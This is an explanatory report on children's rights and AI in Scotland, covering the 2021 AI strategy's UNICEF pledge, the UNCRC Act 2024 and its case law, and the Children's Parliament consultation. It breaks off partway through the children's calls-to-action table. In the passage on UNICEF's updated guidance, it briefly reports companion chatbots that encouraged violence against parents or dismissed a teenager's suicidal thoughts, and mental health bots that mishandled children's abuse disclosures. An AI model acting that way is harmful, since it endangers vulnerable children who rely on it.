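# Children's rights and AI in Scotland: the UNCRC Act and the Children's Parliament project

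## What did Scotland promise children about AI in 2021?

Scotland's approach to children and artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), the 1989 treaty that sets out the rights of everyone under 18. In March 2021 the Scottish Government published the country's first AI strategy, in which it promised that Scotland would adopt guidance on AI for children from UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. The promise was much looser than the word "adopt" suggests. Most of the treaty became enforceable in Scots law in 2024, under an Act of the Scottish Parliament known as the UNCRC Act. Between 2022 and 2025 the charity Children's Parliament worked with 140 children to find out what they want from AI.

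### The treaty, the powers and the organisations

Four of the treaty's articles matter most for AI. Article 2 prohibits discrimination against any child. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in every action that concerns children. Article 12 gives children who can form a view the right to express it on matters that affect them, and adults must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 16 protects children's privacy. All four are relevant when a school buys software to predict which pupils will fall behind. The predictions may be worse for some groups than for others, they may not help the pupil, the school may well not have asked pupils for their views, and somebody has to collect the data.

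The 1989 UNCRC does not mention AI. In a 2021 "general comment" (an official reading of how the treaty applies), the UN committee that oversees it treated AI as part of the digital environment in which children's rights apply. In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, UN bodies still called for existing guidance to be brought together and for more guidance where needed.

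Scotland's power over AI depends on the split between devolved matters, on which the Scottish Parliament can legislate, and reserved matters, which are for the UK Parliament. AI is not on the list of reserved subjects, so the power to regulate a system depends on what it does and who uses it. Schools, the health service, social work and policing are devolved, as are most of the rules on what Scottish public bodies buy. Data protection, consumer protection, product safety, internet services and most equality law are reserved. Scottish ministers can therefore influence how a council chooses and uses an AI tool, but they cannot set the safety standard for a talking toy or change the data protection law its maker must follow. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) did not set out this division. It made identifying Scotland's "regulatory and financial levers"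 a task for the first year, and gave funding and procurement as examples.

To deliver the strategy, the government set up the Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership with The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for data science and AI. The Data Lab's chief executive, Gillian Docherty, became the Alliance's first chair (Scottish Government, *Unlocking the potential of artificial intelligence*). Two other organisations became involved later: Children's Parliament, which uses art, play and discussion to involve children in decisions that affect them, and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

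### What "adopt" committed anyone to do

The pledge to children takes up about a page of the strategy. It follows five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The government said it would be "guided" by them. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect the law and human rights, be open enough for people to challenge its results, and work safely throughout its life, and its makers and operators should be accountable. None of the five mentions children. To fill the gap, the Scottish Government wrote that "we will also adopt UNICEF's policy guidance on AI for children". Two sentences later, it made a weaker commitment: "We will consider its nine requirements in our work."

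"Consider" better describes what the rest of the document provides for. The strategy was not legislation, so a public body could have ignored the UNICEF guidance without breaking the law. Scottish ministers were accountable for the strategy as a whole and were to report on it each year, but the government named no minister, official or agency as responsible for the children's part. It set aside no money for that part either; the £110 million mentioned in the strategy belonged to a separate plan for data infrastructure. The government also gave outsiders no measure for checking whether a school or health board had met a requirement. Only one of the 38 actions in the annex mentions children, and it is a promise to "expand international collaboration on AI and children".

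Some of the other actions did not mention children but could have helped put the guidance into practice: a register of the algorithms that Scottish public bodies use, a public sector AI charter and, "if appropriate", a service to help people seek redress. The firmest language on children was about participation. The Alliance would "specifically seek out" groups who often go unheard, including children, and this was the first part of the promise to produce a result.

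Those involved described the commitment differently. UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world*, published in November 2021, announced that Scotland had "formally adopted" the guidance. The Scottish Government had left the adoption out of the list of commitments in its own launch statement. In *Exploring Children's Rights in AI*, a joint blog post with Aitken and Wong, Steph Wright of the Alliance recalled only that the strategy "also referred to" the guidance.

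The text that Scotland adopted was a draft. The strategy's footnote leads to UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), marked "Draft 1.0". UNICEF had issued it as a working document to stimulate discussion, with a notice that its contents did not necessarily reflect UNICEF's own policies.

### The nine requirements

UNICEF wrote the draft guidance with the Government of Finland after workshops with over 200 experts and officials from 39 countries and with almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. UNICEF had also reviewed 19 national AI strategies and judged their treatment of children "immature", so Scotland was early in giving the subject even a page. The nine requirements apply to any system that children use or that affects them, whether or not it was designed for children.

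The first two are that AI should support children's development and well-being, and that it should include them. UNICEF wanted developers to treat some measure of improved child well-being as a main test of a system's quality and, citing Article 12, wanted children to take part in policy and design. UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'* describes eight trials of the draft. In one, researchers from Honda's research institute in Japan and the European Commission were designing Haru, a prototype robot for children aged 6 to 18, and they involved schoolchildren in Japan and Uganda to learn how they understood fairness and non-discrimination.

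Fairness is the third requirement, and the best-known British failure to meet it was only months old when Scotland made its promise. Aitken and Briggs (2022) describe the case in *Engaging children with AI ethics*. After the pandemic cancelled the exams of 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. It pulled each school's results towards that school's past record, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose grades. The method was unreliable for small classes, which were mostly in private schools, so the teachers' more generous predictions tended to stand there. After protests and legal action, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted. Scotland's exam body also moderated grades by schools' past results that summer, and ministers reversed the downgrades in August. UNICEF recommends testing results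 for different groups of children, continuing to make adjustments, and accepting that there is no single best technical definition of fairness.

UNICEF's fourth and fifth requirements cover privacy and safety. For privacy, it asked organisations to collect no more of children's data than the purpose needs and to give children growing control over it. Its example was internet-connected toys that send a child's conversations and photos to the manufacturer and other companies, some of which Germany had banned. For safety, it asked governments to require child rights impact assessments, even for systems they are only considering buying, and to be willing to stop a system that harms children even if it benefits others. Its example was a 2018 BBC test of two mental health chatbots that had been considered suitable for children. Both failed to respond properly to children's reports of sexual abuse.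 The Scottish Government's strategy also includes a chatbot, presenting Alli-chat, an app to help young people manage their mental health, as a success story. Nothing suggests that Alli-chat had the same fault. But the write-up describes only how the app was developed and what it offers, and reports no test of how it handles a child in danger, which the guidance would have had the government ask about.

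The sixth requirement covers transparency, explainability and accountability. Children should be told, in words suited to their age, when they are dealing with a machine, and no AI system should be the only input to a decision such as a diagnosis or a school place. UNICEF also wanted oversight bodies and a route to redress. This matters most where children never use the system themselves. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Hello Baby programme, another pilot UNICEF documented, aims to prevent maltreatment by using an algorithm and existing government records to sort the families of newborns into tiers of support. The county gives mothers a welcome kit in hospital that explains how to opt out. Newborns cannot use this information themselves, so accountability has to depend on parents and on officials who can check the model.

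The last three concern the adults and institutions around the child. Governments and businesses should learn about children's rights (seven), schools should prepare children for a world with AI (eight), and public policy should supply the funding, research and internet access that make the rest possible (nine). On seven, staff at the clothing retailer H&M already put every AI project through a 30-question ethics checklist, but when they piloted the guidance they recognised that the checklist did not treat children as a distinct group. On eight, UNICEF suggested that countries assess what teachers know about AI before expecting them to teach it. On nine, the partners in a pilot in the Swedish cities of Helsingborg, Lund and Malmö tried the guidance on local projects, including a chatbot companion for preschoolers, and used the results to sketch a national framework of support.

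Scotland has power over only some of these requirements. Teaching about AI is devolved, and so is requiring an impact assessment before a health board buys software. The privacy rules that bind a toy company are reserved to Westminster, and the UK's Information Commissioner produced the practical code on children's data that UNICEF pointed its readers to.

### Later versions, and which one Scotland follows

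UNICEF finished version 2.0 eight months after Scotland's strategy and launched it at an online conference on 30 November and 1 December 2021, according to UNICEF's *Global Forum on AI for Children*. The change made little difference for Scotland, because the summary in UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Policy guidance on AI for children* has the same nine requirements as the draft, with the same recommendations under them.

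Version 3.0, which UNICEF dates to December 2025, changed more. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* lists ten requirements in a new order.

| Version 2.0 (2021) | Closest match in version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|
| 1. Development and well-being | 7. Best interests, development and well-being |
| 2. Inclusion | 8. Inclusion |
| 3. Fairness and non-discrimination | 4. Non-discrimination and fairness |
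| 4. Data and privacy | 3. Data and privacy |
| 5. Safety | 2. Safety |
| 6. Transparency, explainability and accountability | 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability |
| 7. Knowledge of AI and children's rights for governments and businesses | 6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible AI practice |
| 8. Preparing children for AI | 9. Preparing and skilling children for AI |
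| 9. Enabling environment | 10. Enabling environment |
| No separate requirement | 1. Regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance |

For a government, the most important change is the new first requirement, which covers regulation and oversight bodies. In 2020 and 2021, UNICEF included its advice on these in the sixth requirement, among recommendations on plain language and openness. UNICEF has also replaced the old seventh requirement, that governments and businesses should know about children's rights, with one that they should respect those rights.

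UNICEF also added subjects it had barely covered in 2020: AI companions, child labour in the AI supply chain, the environmental cost of AI, AI-generated sexual abuse material, and AI in armed conflict. Companions, which are chatbots that apps offer as friends, therapists or romantic partners, show why an update was due. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) cite reports of bots that encouraged violence against parents or dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. UNICEF's later policy brief, *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), compares how six jurisdictions regulate such products.

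The 2021 strategy leaves unclear which version of UNICEF's text Scotland follows. Its footnote cites the 2020 draft, and the government made no provision for later editions beyond a general promise to review its principles regularly. The online copy in the Scottish AI Alliance's *The Principles for AI in Scotland* keeps the original nine requirements. Under the strategy, a Scottish official who wanted to honour the promise would therefore be working from a text that predates generative AI in the classroom and has been replaced twice by UNICEF.

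### From the promise to Children's Parliament

Before the Turing Institute worked on Scotland's project, UNICEF invited the institute's researchers to pilot its draft guidance. Between June and August 2021 they held 14 hour-long interviews with public sector organisations across the UK, in fields such as health, education and regulation. In *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?*, Briggs, Aitken and Leslie reported goodwill and a fair amount of confusion. Interviewees faced so many guidance documents on children and AI that they did not know which to use. They wanted UNICEF's to be more practical, with recommendations for each sector. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these difficulties were, but the interviewees came from the kind of organisation that Scotland's promise was meant to reach. Their answers suggest that adopting the guidance without adapting it for schools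 or social work would have achieved little.

The organisations also told the researchers that they wanted to involve children but did not know how. One interviewee warned Aitken and Briggs that there were plenty of ways to "prove" inclusion on paper without the children understanding what was going on. Briggs and colleagues conceded that their own study had not involved children either, as they had interviewed only adults, and planned to include children in 2022.

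The Scottish AI Alliance began work on the only action in the strategy's annex that named children. According to its *Develop Scotland's approach to AI and children*, it held an online discussion in September 2021, "Getting AI Right For Every Child", with nearly 100 people from around the world. It then approached Children's Parliament, which by Wright's account had over 25 years of experience in this kind of work, and brought in the Turing team because of the UNICEF pilot. The partners joined UNICEF's Steven Vosloo on the Scottish AI Summit panel *Why is it important to engage children in AI*.

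The Scottish AI Alliance had planned to begin in May or June 2022, but the first workshops took place in late September, in schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirlingshire and Shetland. The strategy included no budget for the promise. The partners funded the work in stages, with the Turing Institute paying for the first phase and the Alliance agreeing to fund the second and third.

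## What does the UNCRC Act require when a public body uses AI with children?

The UNCRC Act has no provisions on AI. Its central rule makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach the UNCRC requirements (the parts of the treaty and two of its optional protocols that the Act copies into Scots law) while carrying out certain devolved functions. A council that uses software to identify struggling pupils may therefore have to show that the software respects their privacy, serves their best interests and treats them fairly. This depends largely on which parliament passed the law the council is acting under, a condition that stems from a dispute over the first version of the bill.

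### From the 2021 bill to the 2024 Act

The Scottish Parliament unanimously passed the first version of the bill in March 2021, the same month the Scottish Government published its AI strategy. It would have bound public authorities wherever their powers came from. The UK Government's Advocate General for Scotland referred the bill to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled on 6 October 2021 that parts of it went beyond the Scottish Parliament's powers. Those parts conflicted with section 28(7) of the Scotland Act 1998, which preserves the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland, even on devolved matters. The Law Society of Scotland's *Scotland at the forefront of children's rights* explains that the bill would have made the effect of UK Acts "conditional" on whether courts found them compatible with the UNCRC.

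The Scottish Government then narrowed the bill so that it would not affect UK Acts. The Scottish Parliament approved the new version on 7 December 2023, and it received Royal Assent on 16 January 2024 under the title *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024). Its main duties came into force on 16 July 2024.

### The compatibility duty

Under the compatibility duty in section 6, a public authority breaks the law if something it does, or fails to do, "in connection with a relevant function" conflicts with the UNCRC requirements. A school could therefore be in breach for never checking an AI tool for errors, as well as for misusing it.

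Under the Act, public authorities include ministers, courts, tribunals and anyone who has some functions "of a public nature". That clearly covers councils, health boards and the police, but the Act exempts the Scottish Parliament.

A private company can become a public authority for part of its work. Under section 6(6), public functions include those that a company carries out under a contract with a public authority, and under section 6(7) a lack of public funding does not by itself exclude a function from the duty. Section 6(8) excludes the company's private acts. A firm that ran an AI tutoring service for a council would probably owe the duty to the pupils it taught, but not when it rented an office or sold the same product to parents. The council would still owe the duty too. The Scottish Government's statutory guidance, *UNCRC (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act 2024*, says that contracting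 out a service does not exempt a public authority. It suggests a contract clause on the UNCRC requirements but does not make one compulsory.

A relevant function must meet two conditions. The Scottish Parliament must have the power to give the authority that function, which rules out reserved matters, and the function must come from an Act of the Scottish Parliament, regulations made under such an Act, or common law. A function that comes from a UK Act therefore falls outside the duty, even if its subject is devolved. The Scottish Government's explanatory notes to the UNCRC Act (2024) give three examples of such UK Acts: the Education (Scotland) Act 1980 and two Acts of 1995, one on children and one on criminal procedure. If the Scottish Parliament inserts a new function into a UK Act, section 42 treats the function as part of that Act, so it also falls outside the duty.

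Under section 6(4), an authority does not break the law, even when carrying out a relevant function, if UK legislation "required or entitled" it to act as it did.

### Taking a case to court

A person can sue a public authority for breaching the duty or can rely on the UNCRC requirements in another case, for instance as a defence when a council sues a family. The court can grant any remedy within its powers that it considers "effective, just and appropriate", so it could declare a council's use of an AI system unlawful or order the council to stop. A court or tribunal can award damages only if it already has the power to do so, and it must consider whether they are necessary to give the person "just satisfaction". Before choosing a remedy, the court must ask the child, where practicable, whether the remedy would be effective.

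The Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland and the Scottish Human Rights Commission can also bring or intervene in cases. This could be especially useful for AI, since a child may never learn that a system has scored them. The Commissioner has already gone to court over the lack of tribunal rules for handling UNCRC arguments. The Commissioner reports in *Commissioner's judicial review prompts commitment from Scottish Government on Tribunal Rules* that the action led ministers to agree a timetable for writing them.

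A claimant has one year from the act complained of to sue, but the time before they turn 18 does not count. A girl born on 1 March 2014 whose school misuses her data in October 2026 could sue until the end of February 2033, because her year starts on her 18th birthday, 1 March 2032. For judicial review, in which the Court of Session examines whether a public body acted lawfully, the limit is three months, so she would have until the end of May 2032. A court can extend either limit if it considers that fair. The Scottish Government advises authorities in its guidance to keep a robust record of their decisions because claims may arrive years later. For an AI tool, a useful record would include which software version produced each result.

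Children have had less success at the tribunal that handles disputes about additional support at school. Its president reported in the Health and Education Chamber's *Tribunal (Additional Support Needs) Forum* (2026) that people had raised UNCRC arguments in 51 cases since July 2024, and that one person had brought a "freestanding" claim, which rests on the UNCRC Act alone. That claim came from a pupil in her final year at an Edinburgh school. She had two medical conditions, one of which could make her kick or throw things involuntarily, and the council would let her return to class only if staff could see a plan that named her diagnoses. The tribunal found in December 2025 that this breached her rights to privacy and education.

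The council appealed, and Lady Poole overturned the decision in *City of Edinburgh Council v SP* (2026). She held that the tribunal can grant remedies only in certain cases under the Additional Support for Learning Act 2004 and the Equality Act 2010, so it had no power to hear a claim based on the UNCRC Act alone. Ministers could give it that power by regulations. Until they do, a pupil with such a claim may have to seek judicial review. The children's rights alliance Together warned in *Rights Empowered* (2026), a commentary on the first cases, that this "severely limits access to justice", because the tribunal is cheaper and much better adapted to children. The tribunal's president has since referred three cases to the Inner House of the Court of Session for a ruling on the tribunal's powers. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Case: XA38/26* gives the hearing date as 8 December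 2026.

### How a court might assess an AI system

None of the cases in Together's July 2026 commentary concerns AI. A court hearing a case about AI would have to rely on general articles of the treaty, and section 4 of the Act lists what it may use to interpret them. The list includes general comments and other findings by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, along with international and comparative law. It does not include UNICEF's guidance on AI, which Scotland promised in 2021 to adopt.

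The most useful item on the list for AI is the committee's General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment. The committee warned that automated data processing and profiling are becoming routine, may interfere arbitrarily or unlawfully with children's privacy, and can affect them later in life. It also recognised that automated decisions can discriminate when they rely on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data. Courts may take the comment into account but do not have to follow it.

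Lady Poole did use General Comment No. 25 in the Edinburgh case. She quoted the committee's view that any interference with a child's privacy should have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose, involve as little data as possible, be proportionate and observe the child's best interests. To decide what is proportionate, both sides accepted a test from human rights law, which has four parts:

- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting the right
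- whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim
- whether something less intrusive would have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim
- whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected

An inaccurate AI tool could fail on the second point, because software that does not identify struggling pupils is unlikely to help the council support them. On the third point, the council would have to explain why teachers' judgement, or a system that used less data, would not have been enough.

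The Edinburgh pupil's case also shows how much evidence such a claim needs. Lady Poole criticised the tribunal for finding a breach without establishing exactly what information the council would share with the 20 to 30 staff. The tribunal had also not given proper weight to the risks to other people, or to the fact that a less intrusive arrangement, in which a support officer accompanied the pupil, had failed. A family challenging an AI tool would probably need to know which records the council put into it, who saw the results and what they did with them. The supplier may hold some of that information. Lady Poole added that the UNCRC "is not the first port of call" and that people should start with more detailed existing law, such as the Equality Act, and turn to the treaty where that law fails to protect them.

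Children have had more success with challenges about the reasons given for decisions. In the Court of Session case *Petition of X for judicial review* (2026), a boy wanted contact with his sister. According to Together, Lord Braid held that the children's hearing (a panel that makes decisions about children's care) had breached the duty by failing to consider the boy's best interests when making a decision about his sister. A hearing must also record how it took a sibling's interests into account. A public body that simply accepted a computer's recommendation would find it hard to explain how it had considered a child's interests.

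### Duties that apply only to ministers

Section 14 requires Scottish ministers to make a Children's Rights Scheme, which sets out how they will comply with the compatibility duty and do more for children's rights. The Scheme must cover children's participation in decisions, complaints procedures they can understand, and their access to justice. Ministers had laid the first Scheme before the Scottish Parliament by August 2026.

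Section 14(3)(f) requires the Scheme to include arrangements to protect children's rights in their dealings with "persons, other than public authorities, who provide services which affect children". This could cover companies that make homework apps and AI companions, which are not bound by the compatibility duty because they have no public functions. But it gives a child no claim against those companies, and ministers can use only devolved powers to protect children from them.

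Ministers must also publish a child rights and wellbeing impact assessment (CRWIA), which examines how a proposal would affect children. Section 17 requires one for every government bill, for almost all regulations that ministers make, and for certain decisions on closing schools to pupils. It also covers strategic decisions about children's rights and wellbeing, as set out in the Scheme, so a national policy on AI in schools could need one. A council does not need one to buy software, although the government encourages other public authorities to carry out CRWIAs as good practice.

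Councils, health boards, the police and other listed bodies must report on what they have done to comply with the duty and publish a version of the report that children can understand. The first reporting period ended on 31 March 2026, and later ones last three years. The Scottish Parliament did not require these reports to cover AI.

### An example: a council's AI tool

Suppose a council buys an AI tool that combines attendance, test results and behaviour records to flag pupils who may need extra help. Education is devolved and the council is a public authority, so the main uncertainty is whether using the tool counts as a relevant function under the Act.

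If the council uses the tool to identify pupils with additional support needs, the duty very probably applies. Councils must identify and support these pupils under the Education (Additional Support for Learning) (Scotland) Act 2004, an Act of the Scottish Parliament. Lady Poole used that Act as her example of an Act to which the compatibility duty may apply. The exception in section 6(4) is unlikely to help the council because no UK Act requires it to use AI for this.

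The council might also use the same list to plan ordinary lessons or move pupils between classes. It would then probably be using its general education functions under the 1980 Act, which are outside the duty according to the explanatory notes. On this reading, a pupil could challenge the first use of the list under the UNCRC Act but not this one, even if both relied on the same inaccurate score.

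Two court decisions make the answer under the 1980 Act less clear. The first reported case under the UNCRC Act, *Procurator Fiscal, Dundee against JH and LL*, concerned the prosecution of two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, in Dundee. The Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service, argued that prosecuting children was not a relevant function. Lord Carloway (2025) rejected this. In a passage quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Pre-trial proceedings against 16- and 17-year-old in Dundee Sheriff Court*, he said the Criminal Procedure (Scotland) Act 1995 did not require the Lord Advocate to prosecute, so the exception for UK legislation did not apply.

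The Court of Session's *Glasgow City Council against James J R Stringfellow and others* (2026) took the same approach to a council. Glasgow wanted to remove a family of travelling showpeople, including a five-year-old girl, from a site in Govan. It argued that the duty did not apply because it was suing under a UK Act of 1973. The judge looked instead at the council's broader function as a housing authority, and noted that on Glasgow's argument "virtually none" of the functions of councils or health boards would be relevant functions. The same reasoning would help a pupil whose council used an AI tool under the 1980 Act, since that Act does not require the council to use AI either.

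*Stringfellow* gives that argument fairly weak support, however. The judge had already decided that the eviction was unlawful under mobile homes legislation, and considered the UNCRC only "for completeness". Glasgow's plans for the site also rested partly on a Scottish Act of 2003, so the judge did not have to rely on UK legislation alone. The judge relied on there being no UK Act that required the eviction, but section 6(4) also protects an authority that a UK Act "entitled" to act as it did. Glasgow has appealed. Public bodies do not always contest the point. In an eviction case that Ampersand Advocates (2026) reported in August, the parties agreed that the body seeking the eviction was carrying out a relevant function. Until an appeal court settles this, a careful council would assume that the duty covers its AI tool whichever Act it is using.

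To comply, the council would have to limit the data it used and test whether the tool worked equally well for different groups of pupils. It would also have to ask pupils for their views and make sure staff could depart from the tool's results. A CRWIA would be voluntary but could help the council in court. Glasgow prepared two in the *Stringfellow* case, and the judge relied on them in finding that the council had properly considered the girl's best interests, although the family complained that the person who wrote them had never done one before.

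The supplier's duties would depend on its role. If it ran the system and produced the list for the council, it would probably be carrying out a public function under contract and would have to comply with the UNCRC requirements itself. Its duties are less clear if it only sold a licence and council staff ran the system. To stay within its powers, the Scottish Parliament limited Article 2 of the treaty, which covers discrimination, to a narrower group of public authorities that probably does not include a private software company. Pupils harmed by a biased tool would therefore have a stronger Article 2 claim against the council than against the company that built it.

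Other obligations come from reserved law and apply whichever education Act the council is using. Under UK data protection law, the council must have a lawful basis for using pupils' data, use no more than it needs and explain clearly what it is doing. It cannot freely reuse attendance records collected for another purpose. It would almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment. If it makes significant decisions about pupils by computer alone, they have extra safeguards, including human intervention. The Information Commissioner enforces these rules across the UK. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, mainly covers search engines and services where users share content. It would not normally apply to a list that only teachers see, though it might apply to some chatbots that pupils use.

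### The gap for UK Acts

Critics accept that the Supreme Court left the Scottish Government with a difficult problem, but many think the resulting Act is too narrow. In *How to Increase the impact of the UNCRC Act*, the legal scholar Elaine Sutherland suggests that the government may have "over-corrected" by leaving out UK Acts altogether. Together calls the Act's coverage a "patchwork" that confuses children and public authorities. In an August 2026 letter to UK ministers, the Scottish Human Rights Commission described a "significant accountability gap" in education, housing, care and criminal justice. It also complained that public bodies were spending time and money arguing about the Act's scope.

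The government argues partly that the gap should shrink. According to the explanatory notes, the duty may cover more functions over time if the Scottish Parliament replaces old UK Acts with its own. The government's guidance also points out that authorities can choose to respect the treaty in all their devolved work unless UK legislation prevents them. In the Children's Rights Scheme, ministers have committed to seeking a solution with the UK Government, and they were due to update the Scottish Parliament in November 2026. The Scottish Human Rights Commission agrees that Scotland could re-enact the old laws one by one, but would prefer a single solution with UK support. In *Why we need to amend the Scotland Act* (2024), the Human Rights Consortium Scotland argued for changing section 28(7) itself.

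The Scottish Parliament has continued to add to the old Acts. In February 2026 it passed the *Children (Withdrawal from Religious Education and Amendment of UNCRC Compatibility Duty)* Act (2026). Once the relevant part is in force, schools will have to consult pupils whose parents want to withdraw them from religious observance, and refuse the request if the pupil still objects after a discussion. This gives effect to children's right to express their views, but the Parliament inserted it into the 1980 Act, so the new function appears to fall outside the compatibility duty.

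The same Act creates another exception to the duty, for when an Act of the Scottish Parliament requires a public authority to act incompatibly with the UNCRC requirements. The government said it wanted to clarify how the law works. The Scottish Human Rights Commission raised "significant concerns" in its *Briefing to MSPs on Stage 3 Proceedings* (2026). Ministers will decide when the exception takes effect. Councils and other listed bodies will then have to notify ministers, the Commissioner and the Commission if they think it applies. The exception is narrower than the one for UK Acts because it covers only what legislation requires, not what it allows. A council that chose to use an AI tool under the 2004 Act could not rely on the exception unless Scottish legislation left the council no other choice.

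## What did the Children's Parliament project do, and what did the children ask for?

Article 12 gives children a right to be heard, but a council that consults nine-year-olds about an AI tool may find that few of them know what AI is. Children's Parliament spent nearly two years on this problem. Its staff taught four classes about AI and their rights, introduced them to people building AI systems, and helped them write 12 calls to action, which the charity published in 2024. The children asked for a say in how adults design and use AI, limits on what companies do with their data, lessons about AI, and human teachers.

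### How the project worked

The classes were in Glasgow, Edinburgh, Shetland and a village near Stirling. Every child who joined became a Member of Children's Parliament. *Exploring Children's Rights and AI*, the Children's Parliament report on stage 1, describes the routine staff used in both years. Whole classes took part in workshops and did "missions", packs of activities that their teachers led between visits. A smaller group of Investigators met online to compare what their classes had said, and spoke for their classmates in public. Staff chose 13 Investigators in the first year and 12 in the second, selecting children who were enthusiastic and might benefit educationally or socially.

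The Turing Institute funded stage 1, which ended in March 2023. The Scottish AI Alliance funded stage 2, which ended in March 2024, and stage 3, which produced teaching materials in 2025.

In Stage 1, which covered the basics of AI, the Turing researchers supplied ten questions to guide the sessions, from what children knew about AI to how they wanted to influence it. They also invented games to explain the technology. In one, the children wrote rules for an AI cat flap that had to let cats through, which introduced the idea that a machine can learn from examples. In another, they collected data at school and acted as a "playground predictor", deciding what equipment a playground would need. In March 2023, the Investigators presented the work as a news broadcast at the Scottish AI Summit, which over 400 people attended.

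Four themes emerged that year: education, fairness and bias, safety and security, and the future of AI. After talking to the children, staff dropped "the future of AI" because it was a catch-all, and split education into lessons about AI and the use of AI in teaching.

In stage 2, each class took one theme and spent a day with an organisation that worked with AI, then a day making art about it. The Glasgow class's theme was safety and security. Digital Skills Education, a technology education company, gave the children anonymous datasets and asked them to work out what they revealed about the people in them. The Edinburgh class visited the University of Edinburgh and built craft models of AI systems for schools 100 years in the future. In Shetland, which had just had very heavy snow, a digital consultancy asked the class how AI could help the islands cope with extreme weather. The next day,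 the children printed placards, which went on show at the 2024 summit.

### The session with the NHS team

The class near Stirling, whose topic was fairness and bias, met a team from the West of Scotland Innovation Hub, which the University of Glasgow runs jointly with the local health board. The team was planning an AI system to help diagnose seizures in babies from video of their movements. They wanted to know how the children felt about AI in healthcare and about using videos of children to train such a system.

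The Children's Parliament stage 2 report, *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2024), says the class trusted people more than software. One child said, "I like speaking to someone who can stop me worrying about things." Another pointed out that a machine trained on every known illness might have no data on a new one, so a doctor would still have to work it out. A third was more willing to rely on the hospital, saying "You'd have to trust it" because the hospital would surely have trained the system properly.

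They disagreed more about data. One child did not mind sharing it to help other people "because it's an algorithm, it's not even a person". Others thought about what the videos would show. One said a child might not want anyone to see part of their body or know what was wrong with them, because "You might be ashamed." Most agreed that adults should ask children for consent. The team's software could turn a moving body into a "skeleton" of tracked points, and the children preferred skeletons or avatars to real footage. They were more willing to share data if they trusted the system and it would help others, including people in countries where healthcare is scarce or expensive.

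The next day the class made a soundscape about fairness with the artist Eye Suriyanon, using homemade instruments. Soon afterwards the Investigators commented on a text that the team had written to explain its system to children. Edmond Ho of the University of Glasgow wrote in the project's final report, Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*, that the children's worries about AI's limits had "reinforced our initial ideas" about keeping a human involved. The session could not settle the question of consent for this system, because babies cannot consent.

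### What the children knew and thought

Only 11 of the 78 children who answered a survey in stage 1 felt confident or very confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives. A ten-year-old in Edinburgh asked, "Is the school bell AI?" and thought it probably was.

A few months later, some of the children were reasoning well about how these systems fail. A ten-year-old in Stirling explained that the playground predictor kept choosing equipment for older children because they used the playground more, and that the younger ones had no way to object. In Edinburgh, the children considered a system that used data from when a child was younger to decide what help that child needed. One said it should also collect information "from now". The same objection could apply to a council tool that uses old records to flag struggling pupils.

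The children did not agree about everything. One in Stirling thought facial recognition could find criminals if its makers trained it to ignore everyone else, while a nine-year-old in Glasgow wanted no AI in the police or military. When the Glasgow class discussed websites and apps that gather personal details, such as names and dates of birth, three quarters were unsure how they felt. One child said that some apps need to know your age. Most were unhappy about companies passing on their data. Over three quarters wanted more rules on what companies may collect, but Children's Parliament reported that the children could not confidently explain why.

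Their views on schools were more developed, though not always consistent. In Edinburgh the children designed a translation device for classmates still learning English, and a maths game that disabled children could play. They disliked the later versions of an imaginary maths app, which watched pupils on video and read their brain waves, and doubted that the app could tell what a child was feeling. Most would let a teacher see data from a learning app, but they were less happy about parents, researchers or companies seeing it.

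Several designs offered emotional support, including a robot called Jimmy that would help children who felt under pressure, for example from exams. The class that designed Jimmy also worried that too much AI in lessons would leave children's emotional needs unmet. Children's Parliament concluded that the children saw some role for AI in emotional support but wanted trusted adults to do most of the caring. A ten-year-old in Shetland gave another reason for keeping teachers: "the robots know everything, and the teachers learn new things through the children".

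The Shetland class also talked about AI "taking over" and doubted that governments would act. When one child suggested writing them a letter, another replied that nobody would react to a letter from a nine-year-old and said "They're going to need a lot of letters".

### The 12 calls to action

Between April and June 2024 the Investigators turned these discussions into three calls for each theme, and presented them to Scottish Government officials, academics and charities at the University of Edinburgh. The children did not attach UNCRC article numbers to the calls. The articles matched to them below broadly follow the links that the Scottish Government drew between AI in schools and the UNCRC in the CRWIA for its school AI guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*. They include the articles on discrimination (2), best interests (3), children's views (12), privacy (16),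 access to suitable information (17), disabled children (23), and the right to education and its aims (28 and 29).

| Theme | What the children asked for | UNCRC articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1. Adults should ask for children's views when they make decisions about designing or using AI. | 12 |
| | 2. Many different people, including children, should help develop AI, so that it takes everybody's lives into account. | 2, 12 |
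| | 3. Adults must make sure that AI does not damage any child's rights, such as the rights to accurate information and to protection from discrimination. | 2, 17 |
| Safety and security | 4. There should be rules on what data companies gather about children, and companies should collect or share it only if absolutely necessary. | 16 |
| | 5. Companies should not train AI on children's data without asking the children. | 12, 16 |
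| | 6. AI is not always safe or trustworthy, so children need more child-friendly information to make informed choices. | 17 |
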